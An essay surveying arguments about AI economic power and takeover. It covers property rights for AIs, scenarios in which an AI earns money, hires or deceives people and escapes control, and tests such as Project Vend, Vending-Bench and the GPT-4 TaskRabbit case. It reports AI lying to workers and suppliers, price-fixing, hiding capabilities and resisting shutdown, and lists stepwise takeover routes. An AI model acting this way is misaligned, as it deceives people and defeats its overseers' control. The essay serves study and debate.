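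Because the supply of land is fixed, a falling share of wealth also lowers people's living standards. In the 57-year example, total wealth grows about 65,000-fold. If land prices rise as much, people can buy only about half as much land as at the start, although they can buy 30,000 times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed. By the time they hold 1% of all wealth, they can buy about a hundredth as much land. People who already owned a farm could keep it, unless a tax on its market value forced them to sell.

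Korinek and Stiglitz think workers can be compensated as long as governments can tax. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so the state can pay workers from part of the landowners' gains without shrinking the economy. The two are less confident about superhuman machines, and end by asking how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny". In an article from Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, Korinek describes an economy run "by the machines and for the machines", with no need for humans. Superintelligent machines, or a few rich people who had enhanced themselves, would take a growing share of scarce resources until most people could no longer afford to live.

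Darden's *AI and the Future of Work* suggests giving people permanent rights to use land and energy as one safeguard. These rights wouldn't shrink as people's share of wealth did, so they would protect against dilution better than a portfolio of stocks. But people would need to enforce them when they had the least economic power. A hectare that feeds a family would be worth far more to the AIs as a site for computers, and the larger that difference, the greater the pressure to change the law.

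### Assadi's case for AI property

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, last edited in January 2026, is the most direct recent defence of the old reassurance. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs, proposes that AIs should own property themselves, so that they would have something to lose if the legal order collapsed. Assadi doesn't claim that AIs would need human workers, and accepts that people might live entirely on rents and dividends.

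The main example is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of goodwill, but mostly because they know total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere. On episode 48 of the AXRP podcast, Assadi recounts that when the Bolsheviks seized land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A world war and a civil war caused some of that decline, so the figures don't isolate the effect of expropriation.

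The host, Daniel Filan, gave the strongest reply. He argued that property rights encourage people to work and invest, but by then humans would do nothing useful. AIs could adopt a rule that only those who produce nothing lose their property, and working AIs would have no reason to worry. Assadi answered that every generation of AI will one day be obsolete and will want to keep its savings, so the rule would eventually threaten them all. Even the most advanced AIs might hesitate to adopt it, because weaker ones that feared for their savings could stop working for the same wages.

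Assadi also considered whether engineers could keep upgrading an AI so that it never became obsolete, and asked why they couldn't upgrade people too. Filan thought upgrading people would be much harder, since nobody designed the human brain to be upgraded. The answer about obsolescence is also weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose rule would separate AIs from humans rather than the useful from the useless. Under that rule, an obsolete AI's savings would be safe because it would still be an AI.

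Assadi considers that rule too, and argues that "AIs against humans" becomes a natural division mainly if people keep AIs as slaves. If many kinds of AI develop gradually inside mixed organisations, they will have no obvious reason to side with one another. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man is safe from it. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so AIs may be unable to read one another's minds and may have to judge one another by past behaviour, as people do.

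Assadi allows for large exceptions. A single AI that could defeat everyone else would not need anyone's trust. Assadi thinks such an AI could come from a software intelligence explosion, a burst of self-improvement on a fixed stock of computers, and puts the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%. Tasmania is the historical case that troubles Assadi most. British settlers there in the nineteenth century met a much weaker society and shared no law with it. They killed many of the Tasmanians, sent the survivors to a penal colony and took everything. Assadi concludes that AIs are more likely to expropriate people if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly. The argument is therefore strongest if takeoff is slow and many AIs compete.

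It is also unclear why a company would pay to build an AI that keeps its own wages. Filan suspected the proposal was secretly a way to pause AI development. Assadi replied that companies would train AIs to want to hand over their wages, which would give the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, the problem of making AIs want what people want. Filan objected that a company able to do that could train an AI to do anything else the company wanted, and would hardly need property rights for safety. Assadi agreed that property rights would have little point if alignment were certain to last, but expects values to drift over many generations of AI. A compromise would give the maker a fixed share of the AI's earnings.

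The proposal protects people's property against seizure but not against dilution, which it could speed up. An AI that keeps its wages and invests them adds to the 1% that grows at 30%. Millidge instead recommends preventing the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. Which policy is safer depends on whether a revolt by AIs without property is a greater danger than the slow growth of wealthy AIs.

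### Salib and Goldstein's peace through trade

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to own property, but they expect safety to come from trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from present law, under which an AI is its maker's property. An owner who finds that an AI has different goals will want to retrain it or shut it down, and a capable AI will want to prevent that. Salib explained on episode 44 of AXRP (2025) that this conflict can arise even if the AI's goals differ from ours only in part.

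In their model, each side can either attack the other or leave it alone, and the payoffs are invented. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

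Courts can enforce small contracts, though. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. If each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a single victory. To trade this way, the AI needs the right to make contracts, own what it earns and sue anyone who damages it. Both sides might still attack, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. According to *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an AI that wants autonomy may try to escape its owners, or it may seek legal rights that let it pursue its goals openly.

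The result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein allow. They write that if the players cared less about later gains, more exchanges would generally be enough to compensate. But if each exchange yields a gain of 3, and each gain is worth d times the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would prefer to attack, however long the trade could last. Larger or more frequent exchanges would raise this limit.

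Trade also requires that people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which means that it can pay to hire somebody who is worse than you at a job. In their example, Alice bills clients $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost $500 in lost fees. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing time for something it valued more.

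This works if the AI is short of computer chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, every worker uses up some of what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Even when comparative advantage makes a trade worthwhile for both sides, it doesn't guarantee that the human's pay will cover food and rent. In Hanson's scenario, upload wages fell below what a human needs to live while trade flourished.

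The paper also describes when giving AIs rights would make things worse. An AI strong enough to be a threat, but not yet sure to win, could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared or needed people. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, and ban them from investing in weapons or political influence. The danger still seems hard to rule out, because any AI that can earn money can buy computing power, and the bans work only while people can enforce them. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights such an AI would attack anyway, so rights at worst delay the conflict. This assumes that people couldn't use the time before granting rights to make the AI safer, or decide not to build it.

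### The kind of ownership that would be needed

By 2026 few of these writers still defended the original reassurance about property rights. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's retired humans still live on their investments, and Assadi argues that people could do so safely if AIs owned property under the same law. Salib and Goldstein argue that ownership alone is not enough. They note that AIs might trade peacefully for people's resources, but only until the AIs have bought what they want. After that, people would need to offer work that AIs still value.

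Investments would protect people who do no work only if AIs depended on the same courts and property records as people, so that they couldn't cancel human titles without endangering their own. Every AI and alliance of AIs would also have to be too weak to ignore everyone else. People would need to own a broad share of the AI businesses and reinvest enough of the returns for their wealth to grow as fast as those businesses. Even then, they would want their access to food, land and energy to depend on something more secure than their share of total wealth, since a small difference in growth rates can shrink that share to almost nothing.

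AIs do not yet have the stake in property law that the argument requires. Their makers own them and can legally take whatever they earn. Assadi doesn't think current models should have property rights, because they lack goals that persist from one task to the next.

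## A single AI that earns money and hires people

An AI has no need of property rights if somebody else will hold the bank account. In the scenario that became common on SL4, and later on LessWrong, a single AI gets hold of money and uses it to buy help from people who mostly don't know whom they are working for. It goes roughly like this:

1. The AI gets an internet connection, either because its makers give it one or because it talks somebody into it.
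2. It gets money by working online, trading or stealing.
3. It pays or deceives people into doing whatever needs hands, a face or a signature.
4. With their help it acquires machines that let it act in the physical world directly.
5. It stops needing the people.

The arguments about law are weaker in this scenario because the AI trades with people only temporarily. The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe depends on each side expecting thousands more profitable exchanges. An AI that expects to need people for only a few more weeks has little to lose by cheating them.

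Subscribers to SL4 argued about whether an AI could manage the first step, persuading a person to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this on one of them, Nathan Russell. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text chat, and Russell played the guard. Russell was confident that nothing could persuade him to release the AI, but he released it. The two agreed to keep the conversation secret, so outsiders can't tell which argument worked, or whether it would have worked on somebody with more at stake.

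### One errand in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky set out the best-known version of the scenario in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He imagines a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people inside would use all their ingenuity to find the quickest way to build faster arms.

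An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would be in the same position. A year of thought would take it 31 seconds, so a three-day delivery would take about 8,000 years of its time. It would want to stop depending on couriers and human hands as soon as it could.

Yudkowsky's imagined way out is molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. The AI solves a hard scientific problem, orders custom materials from commercial laboratories by email, and finds someone to do a simple physical task with them. The result is a crude tool, which the AI uses to make better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take a week.

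In Yudkowsky's scenario, money comes up at one step, when the AI needs a person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into running an errand. The AI would presumably have to pay the laboratories too, though Yudkowsky doesn't discuss how. He wrote that once the AI has its own fast machinery, it need not bother with robot armies, blackmail or "subtle economic coercion".

Yudkowsky considered an AI that gets rich, but he thought people who imagine AIs making money on the stock market are picturing very clever humans. If AIs were like that, a hostile one would be about as dangerous as a hostile genius. Many of them together might come to dominate the world economy, which he counted as a catastrophe if their goals were worthless. But he doubted that AI would advance from the level of an amoeba to that of a village idiot and then stop at genius. He set the economic route aside because he expected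 AI to pass quickly through the stage at which it would need the economy to gain power.

Wealth comes up once more in the chapter, after the first AI to pull ahead has already gained most of the power that matters. The AI then uses "economic domination", blackmail or covert action to hold back rival projects.

The scientific leap is the weak point, because the AI has to work out by thought alone what normally takes years of experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved a related problem in 2020, predicting the shapes of proteins, and no molecular factories followed. AlphaFold is a narrow tool with no plans of its own, so this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but it suggests that the science he named was only a small part of what the AI would need.

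### The 2014 request for other routes

By 2014 the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and some of its staff wanted a longer list of ways an AI could take over. In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, Katja Grace (2014) asked LessWrong's readers how an AI might get from an internet-connected computer to control of substantial physical resources if Yudkowsky's route were unavailable. Grace argued that a list would help people prepare, and that concrete pictures of doom would probably motivate them more than abstract arguments did. Grace asked for suggestions that relied on technology ordinary scientists expected within 15 years (by 2029).

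Many replies involved breaking into computers, but some stayed within the law. One commenter pointed out that the AI could get its resources "entirely legitimately" by running a very successful business. For example, Google's founders could have built an AI first, and the AI could then have invented the search engine and the business model. If people would destroy such an AI once they discovered it, it would rather build its position slowly and make itself invaluable to the public long before anyone learned what it was.

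Other scenarios described how the AI could make and use money from day to day. It could take jobs on freelancing sites, run a hundred popular blogs for the advertising revenue, and rent more computers with the proceeds. It could pose as an investor, sending founders money and good advice by email without ever meeting them. It could also hire several builders to make different parts of a factory, so that none of them knew what the whole factory was for.

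One commenter proposed a rule to keep magic out of the discussion. The AI could have any skill that some human has had, and could use it in many places at once without tiring or making mistakes, but it could have no abilities beyond that. The rule excluded nanotechnology, and the commenter would also have excluded getting rich overnight by "cracking the stock market". Freelancing was easily allowed, and the only obstacle was clients who wanted to see a face. Recruiting a loyal secret organisation was harder to justify. Many people know how to do each step, but the commenter admitted that the whole plan sounded like another version of "solve nanotech and then eat the world".

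### Objections to the lawful business

A skeptic asked how one company could come to control a significant fraction of the world's resources without running into competition law. Another commenter said that even a monopoly of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, would bring in only a billion or two dollars a year, while world output was about 85 trillion. The commenter thought a takeover would require a quarter of world output, or roughly one worker in four on the AI's payroll.

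Holding world output fixed, a business that starts with a billion dollars a year has to grow about 21,000-fold to get there. At a yearly growth rate of g, that takes:

t = ln 21,250 ÷ ln(1 + g)

This would take 14 years for a business that doubles every year, 25 years at 50% annual growth and 55 years at 20%. For most of that time, the business would be among the largest companies in the world, which regulators and journalists scrutinize first. The AI could spread its wealth over thousands of firms with no visible connection, but it would then need legal cover for each of them.

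The skeptic also pointed out that the US government spent more in a year than the ten largest companies were worth. By 2026 the ten largest were worth several times the yearly federal budget. The comparison was never exact, because a company can't spend its market value, but it is no longer as reassuring as it was in 2014.

The skeptic also wrote that an AI chief executive could negotiate a merger but couldn't hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas. Another commenter replied that an AI in charge of Google could buy robot makers or fund bioengineering without saying why, and that the press would invent cover stories for it. Google had been buying robot makers at the time, which the commenter said raised questions about who, or what, was running the company. Both sides have a point, because executives have wide freedom to make legal purchases but very little to order crimes.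 An AI taking the lawful route would therefore have to make every purchase look like ordinary business until the end.

Some readers objected to the whole exercise. One called it a request for scary stories, and another offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. Nobody with a slide rule can compete, so the AI ends up doing the sums for every big company and takes over the world. In reality, everyone got calculators. The point of the parody is that such stories give one AI an advantage from technology that everyone else will soon have too.

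That objection seriously weakens the idea of an AI that gets rich by freelancing. If one AI can do a designer's job, its makers can probably sell the same skill to anyone, and the price of design work falls, as the price of legal work fell in Hanson's example. A lone AI earns a lot only while it can do things that no AI on the market can.

People at MIRI disagreed about the request. A senior staff member wrote that MIRI didn't favour asking for stories about the Singularity, because they draw attention to vivid but unlikely scenarios and give people a false sense of understanding. A colleague answered that the post was a deliberate request, made in preparation for a project. Part of the disagreement was about how strong the AI would be. If it is far cleverer than people, blocking the routes on a list achieves little because it will find others. One reader guessed that there was a 30% chance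 of an AI no cleverer than humans, and a 60% chance that such an AI would have to act quickly, before people shut it down. Together, those guesses imply an 18% chance of a world in which modest defences would help.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the scenario more systematic. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary that Grace wrote for a LessWrong reading group, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI would use economic productivity to make money to spend on taking over the world. An AI strong in one superpower may be able to acquire the others.

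Bostrom says an AI has a superpower in some area only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation in that area. A program that outperforms every bank on Wall Street would fall far short of having an economic superpower. An AI that did have one would hardly need to use its money to gain power in other ways.

In Bostrom's sequence, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret, then acts openly. It earns money during the secret stage, when it pretends to be friendly and may escape its makers' control. Bostrom therefore keeps Yudkowsky's assumptions that self-improvement comes early and that people are useful to the AI only for a while, but he relies less on one particular invention and allows the AI more time to plan.

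The reading group argued about a trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars. One member thought the world would shut its stock markets before it tolerated this, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to turn up in person and sign in blood to prove they weren't a robot. Another worried more about an AI that ran a shipping company, because it would know how to deal with the physical world. Trades are also easier to undo than a fleet is to take back, and American exchanges cancelled thousands of them within a day of the "flash crash" of May 2010.

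Grace's summary also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that more intelligence would bring a matching increase in power. He argued that brains had grown far more before humans appeared than afterwards, without a matching gain in power. Bostrom compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asked whether the gap between an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

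### Sable, and the many routes

Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story for 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model called Sable. Sable runs on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and thinks as much in that time as a person could in about fourteen thousand years.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the accompanying video retelling describe what Sable does with this time. Galvanic gives Sable a batch of mathematics problems. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. It solves a few other problems in a way that makes the next round of training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. Later, its copies break into Galvanic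 and replace the company's smaller model with one of Sable's choosing, and a global pandemic follows.

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the single AI, the speed and the secrecy of the older versions, but the route matters less to them. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that they chose a story that was "plausible and easy to write", and that Sable follows one route among many. They also sketch a slow alternative in which AI spreads through more and more of the economy. The systems often do things nobody quite intended, people patch the problems, and everything is mostly fine until, one ordinary day, AIs acting together could cut people out if they tried. In this version, no AI has to find a way to start earning money, because people have already given it the work.

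Yudkowsky warned in a 2008 chapter that each added detail makes a story less likely, though often more convincing. That doesn't settle whether the scenario is plausible, because an AI may be able to try more than one plan. If, for illustration, a plan has five steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the plan succeeds 33% of the time. An AI that can try five such plans in turn succeeds 86% of the time, but only 49% if each failure has a 50% chance of exposing it and ending its attempts. People who find the scenario implausible tend to focus on the number of steps in a plan, while those who fear it focus on the number of plans the AI could try. How much either number matters depends on whether a failed attempt exposes the AI.

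### The point at which it no longer needs anyone

Every version ends with an AI that can do without people, and money might matter most at this stage. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives a test for this independence. If everyone died of plague one day, AI systems would have to repair their surroundings and keep the power plants running. To expand, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips.

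Yudkowsky's molecular machines would have let the AI bypass all of this within days. Without them, the AI has to buy or build the mines, power plants and chip factories, and employ people to run them until robots can take over. A participant in the 2014 thread similarly argued that if an AI killed most of humanity with a disease, the scattered survivors would be too few to keep making computer chips.

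So the less one believes that an AI would have a technological shortcut to power, the more important the economic route becomes. An AI that needs only one errand done can pay for it with a stolen credit card, but one that needs an industrial base has to invest heavily for years, unless somebody else builds the base for it. In 2026 no industrial base could sustain itself without people, so an AI that got rid of them then would have destroyed its own supply of chips and electricity.

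### Tests of whether an AI can earn

The premise that an AI could support itself was pure speculation in 2008. Since 2025 researchers have been able to test it.

*Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and chatted with customers. It was also an employer in a small way, because it could ask people from Andon Labs, which ran the experiment with Anthropic, to restock the shelves for an hourly fee.

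Claudius lost money over about a month. A customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to send payments to an account it had made up. On 1 April it announced it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business.

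In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop used newer models and better tools and mostly stopped losing money, but Claudius still needed people to catch its mistakes. For example, it favored a contract to fix the price of onions in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs tested the same skill in a simulation called *Vending-Bench*. The AI starts with 500 dollars and a vending machine, pays a daily fee of 2 dollars, and has to order stock, set prices and collect the takings over a long period. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about 2,200 dollars, while the one person who tried finished with 844. But some runs failed badly. In one, the model misunderstood its situation, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee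 to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Andon Labs later made the test harder and extended it to a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned its 500 dollars into about 8,000. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it promised refunds it didn't send and lied to suppliers. In a version with several machines, it also agreed on prices with competitors.

These results are better evidence of Claude's abilities than of its intentions. Claude was following an instruction to make money, and a model that believes its customers are simulated may treat real ones better. Still, nobody told it to cheat on refunds. An AI can find that dishonesty is profitable without seeking power, and an owner who asks only about profit may never learn how it made the money.

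### Freelance work

Remote work is probably a better model than a shop for how an AI would first earn money, because there are no goods to stock or store. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as product designs, architectural drawings, videos and small games. The average project had taken a professional about 29 hours and cost a little over 600 dollars. They gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

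In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Raising an agent's success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% can turn a loss into a profit. Suppose each job pays 600 dollars, the client pays only for acceptable work, and each attempt costs 50 dollars in computing. At 2.5%, the agent earns an average of 15 dollars per attempt and loses 35 after paying for computing. At 41.3%, it earns about 248 dollars and makes a profit of 198. It breaks even at a success rate of about 8%.

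A freelancer with that record would have trouble finding a second client, because more than half the customers would get unusable work and freelancing sites publish ratings. The agent would do better if it could predict which jobs it would fail and turn them down, but the index doesn't measure that ability. It doesn't cover finding clients, agreeing on a price or opening an account to receive the money either. The parody of 1920 also applies, since anyone can rent the same model and undercut the agent's price.

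Even so, the premise that an AI could earn money has held up well. In 2014 it was reasonable to doubt that a machine could make a living online under the ordinary rules for people. By late 2026 an agent could do a large share of paid online work to a professional standard, although in these tests a person assigned the work and someone else owned any earnings.

### Tests of whether it can hire

The first well-known case of an AI using a hired person dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, told the model that its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down. To get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out software, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. The worker asked half-jokingly whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should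 make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) made the story famous, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. The same document reports that GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without assistance. The test showed that a model given a goal could lie to achieve it, and that the lie could work on a person who was already suspicious, but it couldn't show whether a model would choose such a goal for itself.

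In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman advertised a way for AI agents to hire people. People list their skills and location on the site, and AI agents can find them, assign them tasks and pay them in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes the site as something that "seems like a joke—and probably is". One AI offered 100 dollars to anyone who would stand in a crowded place holding a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Another offered 5 dollars for photographs.

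The founder said that the site had 10,000 users within 48 hours. That figure counts people who signed up to be hired, not agents that were hiring or people who got paid. In *I Tried RentAHuman* (2026), written for *Wired*, the reporter Reece Rogers describes offering to work for as little as 5 dollars an hour and applying for several tasks, but earning nothing after two days. Much of the work on offer was publicity for AI start-ups, which suggests that people were using agents to hire other people for marketing.

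The registrations support one part of the old scenario. Many people are willing to take instructions from a machine if it pays them, so an AI wouldn't necessarily have to pretend to be human. But in its first weeks the site showed no evidence of AIs with money and purposes of their own. Somebody had presumably set up each agent and filled its wallet, in which case the AI was acting for a person, rather than a person acting as the AI's proxy.

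### Hiring without being noticed

None of these tests required the AI to hide from the people running them. Anthropic's staff knew that an AI ran the shop and could read its messages, and the researchers in the TaskRabbit test could see GPT-4's reasoning as it planned the lie. Test scores also can't rule out the concealment that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, because a model that holds back, as Sable does with its mathematics, gets the same score as one that lacks the ability.

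Hiring makes secrecy harder, because every worker is a possible witness. If each worker has a 1% chance of working out what is going on and reporting it, an AI that needs only one, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 version, has a 99% chance of staying hidden. With a hundred workers the chance falls to 37%, and with a thousand it is close to zero. The slow, lawful version needs far more than a thousand, so it can't depend on the AI staying hidden.

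The commenters of 2014 assumed that the AI would hide behind invented people, such as a busy investor, a shy genius, or a founder who never appears on video. By 2026 companies were openly giving AI agents budgets and work to hand out. In that setting, the scenario would have to depend on people noticing the AI and seeing nothing wrong. A worker who knows that the client is an AI, and that this is normal, has no particular reason to ask what the job is for.

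## Would there be years of AI commerce before any takeover?

Companies could openly give AI agents budgets in 2026 because AI had been an ordinary product for several years. In 2004, it was far from obvious to SL4's subscribers that there would ever be such a period of AI commerce. That December, Justin Corwin wrote an essay on how much money AI might make. He conceded that a cautious estimate was "nearly impossible" because it depended on several assumptions. AI would have to affect the economy before it changed everything else, and progress would have to level off long enough for people to sell AI products and judge their worth. The developers would also have to keep control of their invention, although governments might take it over, rivals might make the same breakthrough and thieves might copy the software.

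Corwin expected AI to develop through "an accelerating series of plateaus", starting at about the intelligence of a simple animal. Each design would improve until it reached its limits, and researchers would then need a new theory to go further. In the meantime companies could sell the AI they had. Ordinary software already did the jobs that programmers could spell out in advance. AI would first take the jobs that were too general or too expensive to program but not hard enough to need a person. It would then replace ordinary programs as it got cheaper and people as it got more capable. Corwin admitted having no real evidence of how long this would last, and thought hopes of profit would mean little once a new kind of intelligence had arrived.

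Yudkowsky replied on 29 December that Corwin had left out recursive self-improvement. If AI improved only as fast as people built faster computers, there could be "a nice little decade when AI makes money". But an AI less capable than a person might become able to improve itself and immediately go FOOM, and then "this decade does not exist". Commercial success could even set off the takeoff. If an AI earned a billion dollars, the company's directors might spend the money on a supercomputer for it.

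Yudkowsky accepted that AI progress could plateau. He had described plateaus in an earlier paper, but he had plotted ability against hardware, efficiency and knowledge rather than time, so a plateau could still be brief. If human researchers would need five years to find the theory that leads off a plateau, an AI doing the same research a hundred times faster would need 18 days, which leaves little time for commerce.

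Yudkowsky also thought Corwin was counting the same doubt several times. Corwin had called it "most likely" that AI would redefine human life, but kept returning to the chance that it wouldn't. Yudkowsky compared this to betting on a coin that is probably biased. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the coin is biased to land heads nine times out of ten, and a 20% chance that it is fair. The probability of three heads in a row is then 61%. Someone who multiplies by the 80% again for every toss, and forgets that a fair coin can also land heads, gets only 37%. An investor who discounts each consequence of self-improvement separately makes the same mistake, and may end up ignoring the possibility altogether.

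All this shows only that a commercial period might not happen. Yudkowsky's own earlier views left room for one. In 1998 a critic on the Extropians list asked why an isolated "seed AI", a program built to improve itself, should find a long run of easy improvements. Yudkowsky replied that he fully expected "a long period while we add more computers" and adjust the code, with the breakthrough coming afterwards. An AI at that stage might well be useful to somebody. By 2004 he was describing twenty years of gradual economic development as something people "like to fantasize about".

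### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the 2008 debate, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), by asking readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions on improving them this way. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep the important improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

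He thought it would take a lot. Tools improve one another all the time, and sometimes a group of them improves especially fast, but these bursts usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Probably few groups have ever been so far ahead with so general a technology. Yet the team never became remarkably productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones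 usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that works in secret cuts itself off from that community. On this view, developers get to later versions partly by selling early ones.

Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to be doing something on the scale of the first animal brains or the first human brains. He considered even farming, which was on Hanson's list, too low a standard. But if an innovation looked much bigger than farming, he saw no reason to expect it to have a smaller impact. He added that he would be suspicious if the people at UberTool talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan wouldn't do that.

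Yudkowsky thought human brains and Engelbart's team differed largely in how fast a competitor's output becomes its own input. An AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer, whereas Engelbart's mouse didn't make him any cleverer.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a team's first round of improvements adds 20% to its original output, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before:

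total gain = 20% ÷ (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If r is 0.5, the team ends up 40% more productive. If r is 0.9, it ends up three times as productive as at the start. If r is 1 or more, the gains never run out. Engelbart's r was evidently low. Hanson saw no reason to expect a much higher r from a small team of AIs, but Yudkowsky did.

Hanson listed conditions that decide how far one competitor can pull ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added several. Competitors stay close together if information leaks, if they share standards, or if they need inputs from one another, so that the winner's gains also go to its suppliers. They move apart if early wins make later ones easier. Hanson thought information had come to leak much more easily over time. One form of life had eliminated all trace of its rivals, but farming and industry had spread to many groups, so he expected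 the next big change to have many winners too.

### Christiano's gradual rise

Hanson expected AI to begin with uploads, but machine learning advanced much faster than brain scanning. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that change would be gradual even without uploads. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

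People called this a "slow" takeoff, though four years is not long. Christiano argued that AI would already have changed the world a great deal by the time anyone could build a superintelligence. Whoever can build a powerful system could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and companies would build and sell such systems because they would still be worth a lot of money. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement should come before one that is great at it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

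Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse version doesn't always come first. There was no nearly working atomic bomb that destroyed a tenth of a city, and chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours, have not built a tenth of a space programme. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a small change could release abilities that had never been developed. The essay compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees its sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful, so Christiano expected them to leave few such easy gains unclaimed.

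Yudkowsky had two further reasons to doubt that commerce would give much warning. Governments approve new technology slowly, so the world might end before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car, even if such cars had worked for years. An AI might also hide what it can do. If its IQ were 200 and doubling every six months, and it needed an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, it would do best to act stupid for a year, and its makers would see disappointing products until the catastrophe.

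Both are reasons why powerful AI might exist without showing up in anyone's financial accounts. Neither shows that AI would fail to find customers in trades that need no permit, such as writing software.

### Customers came first

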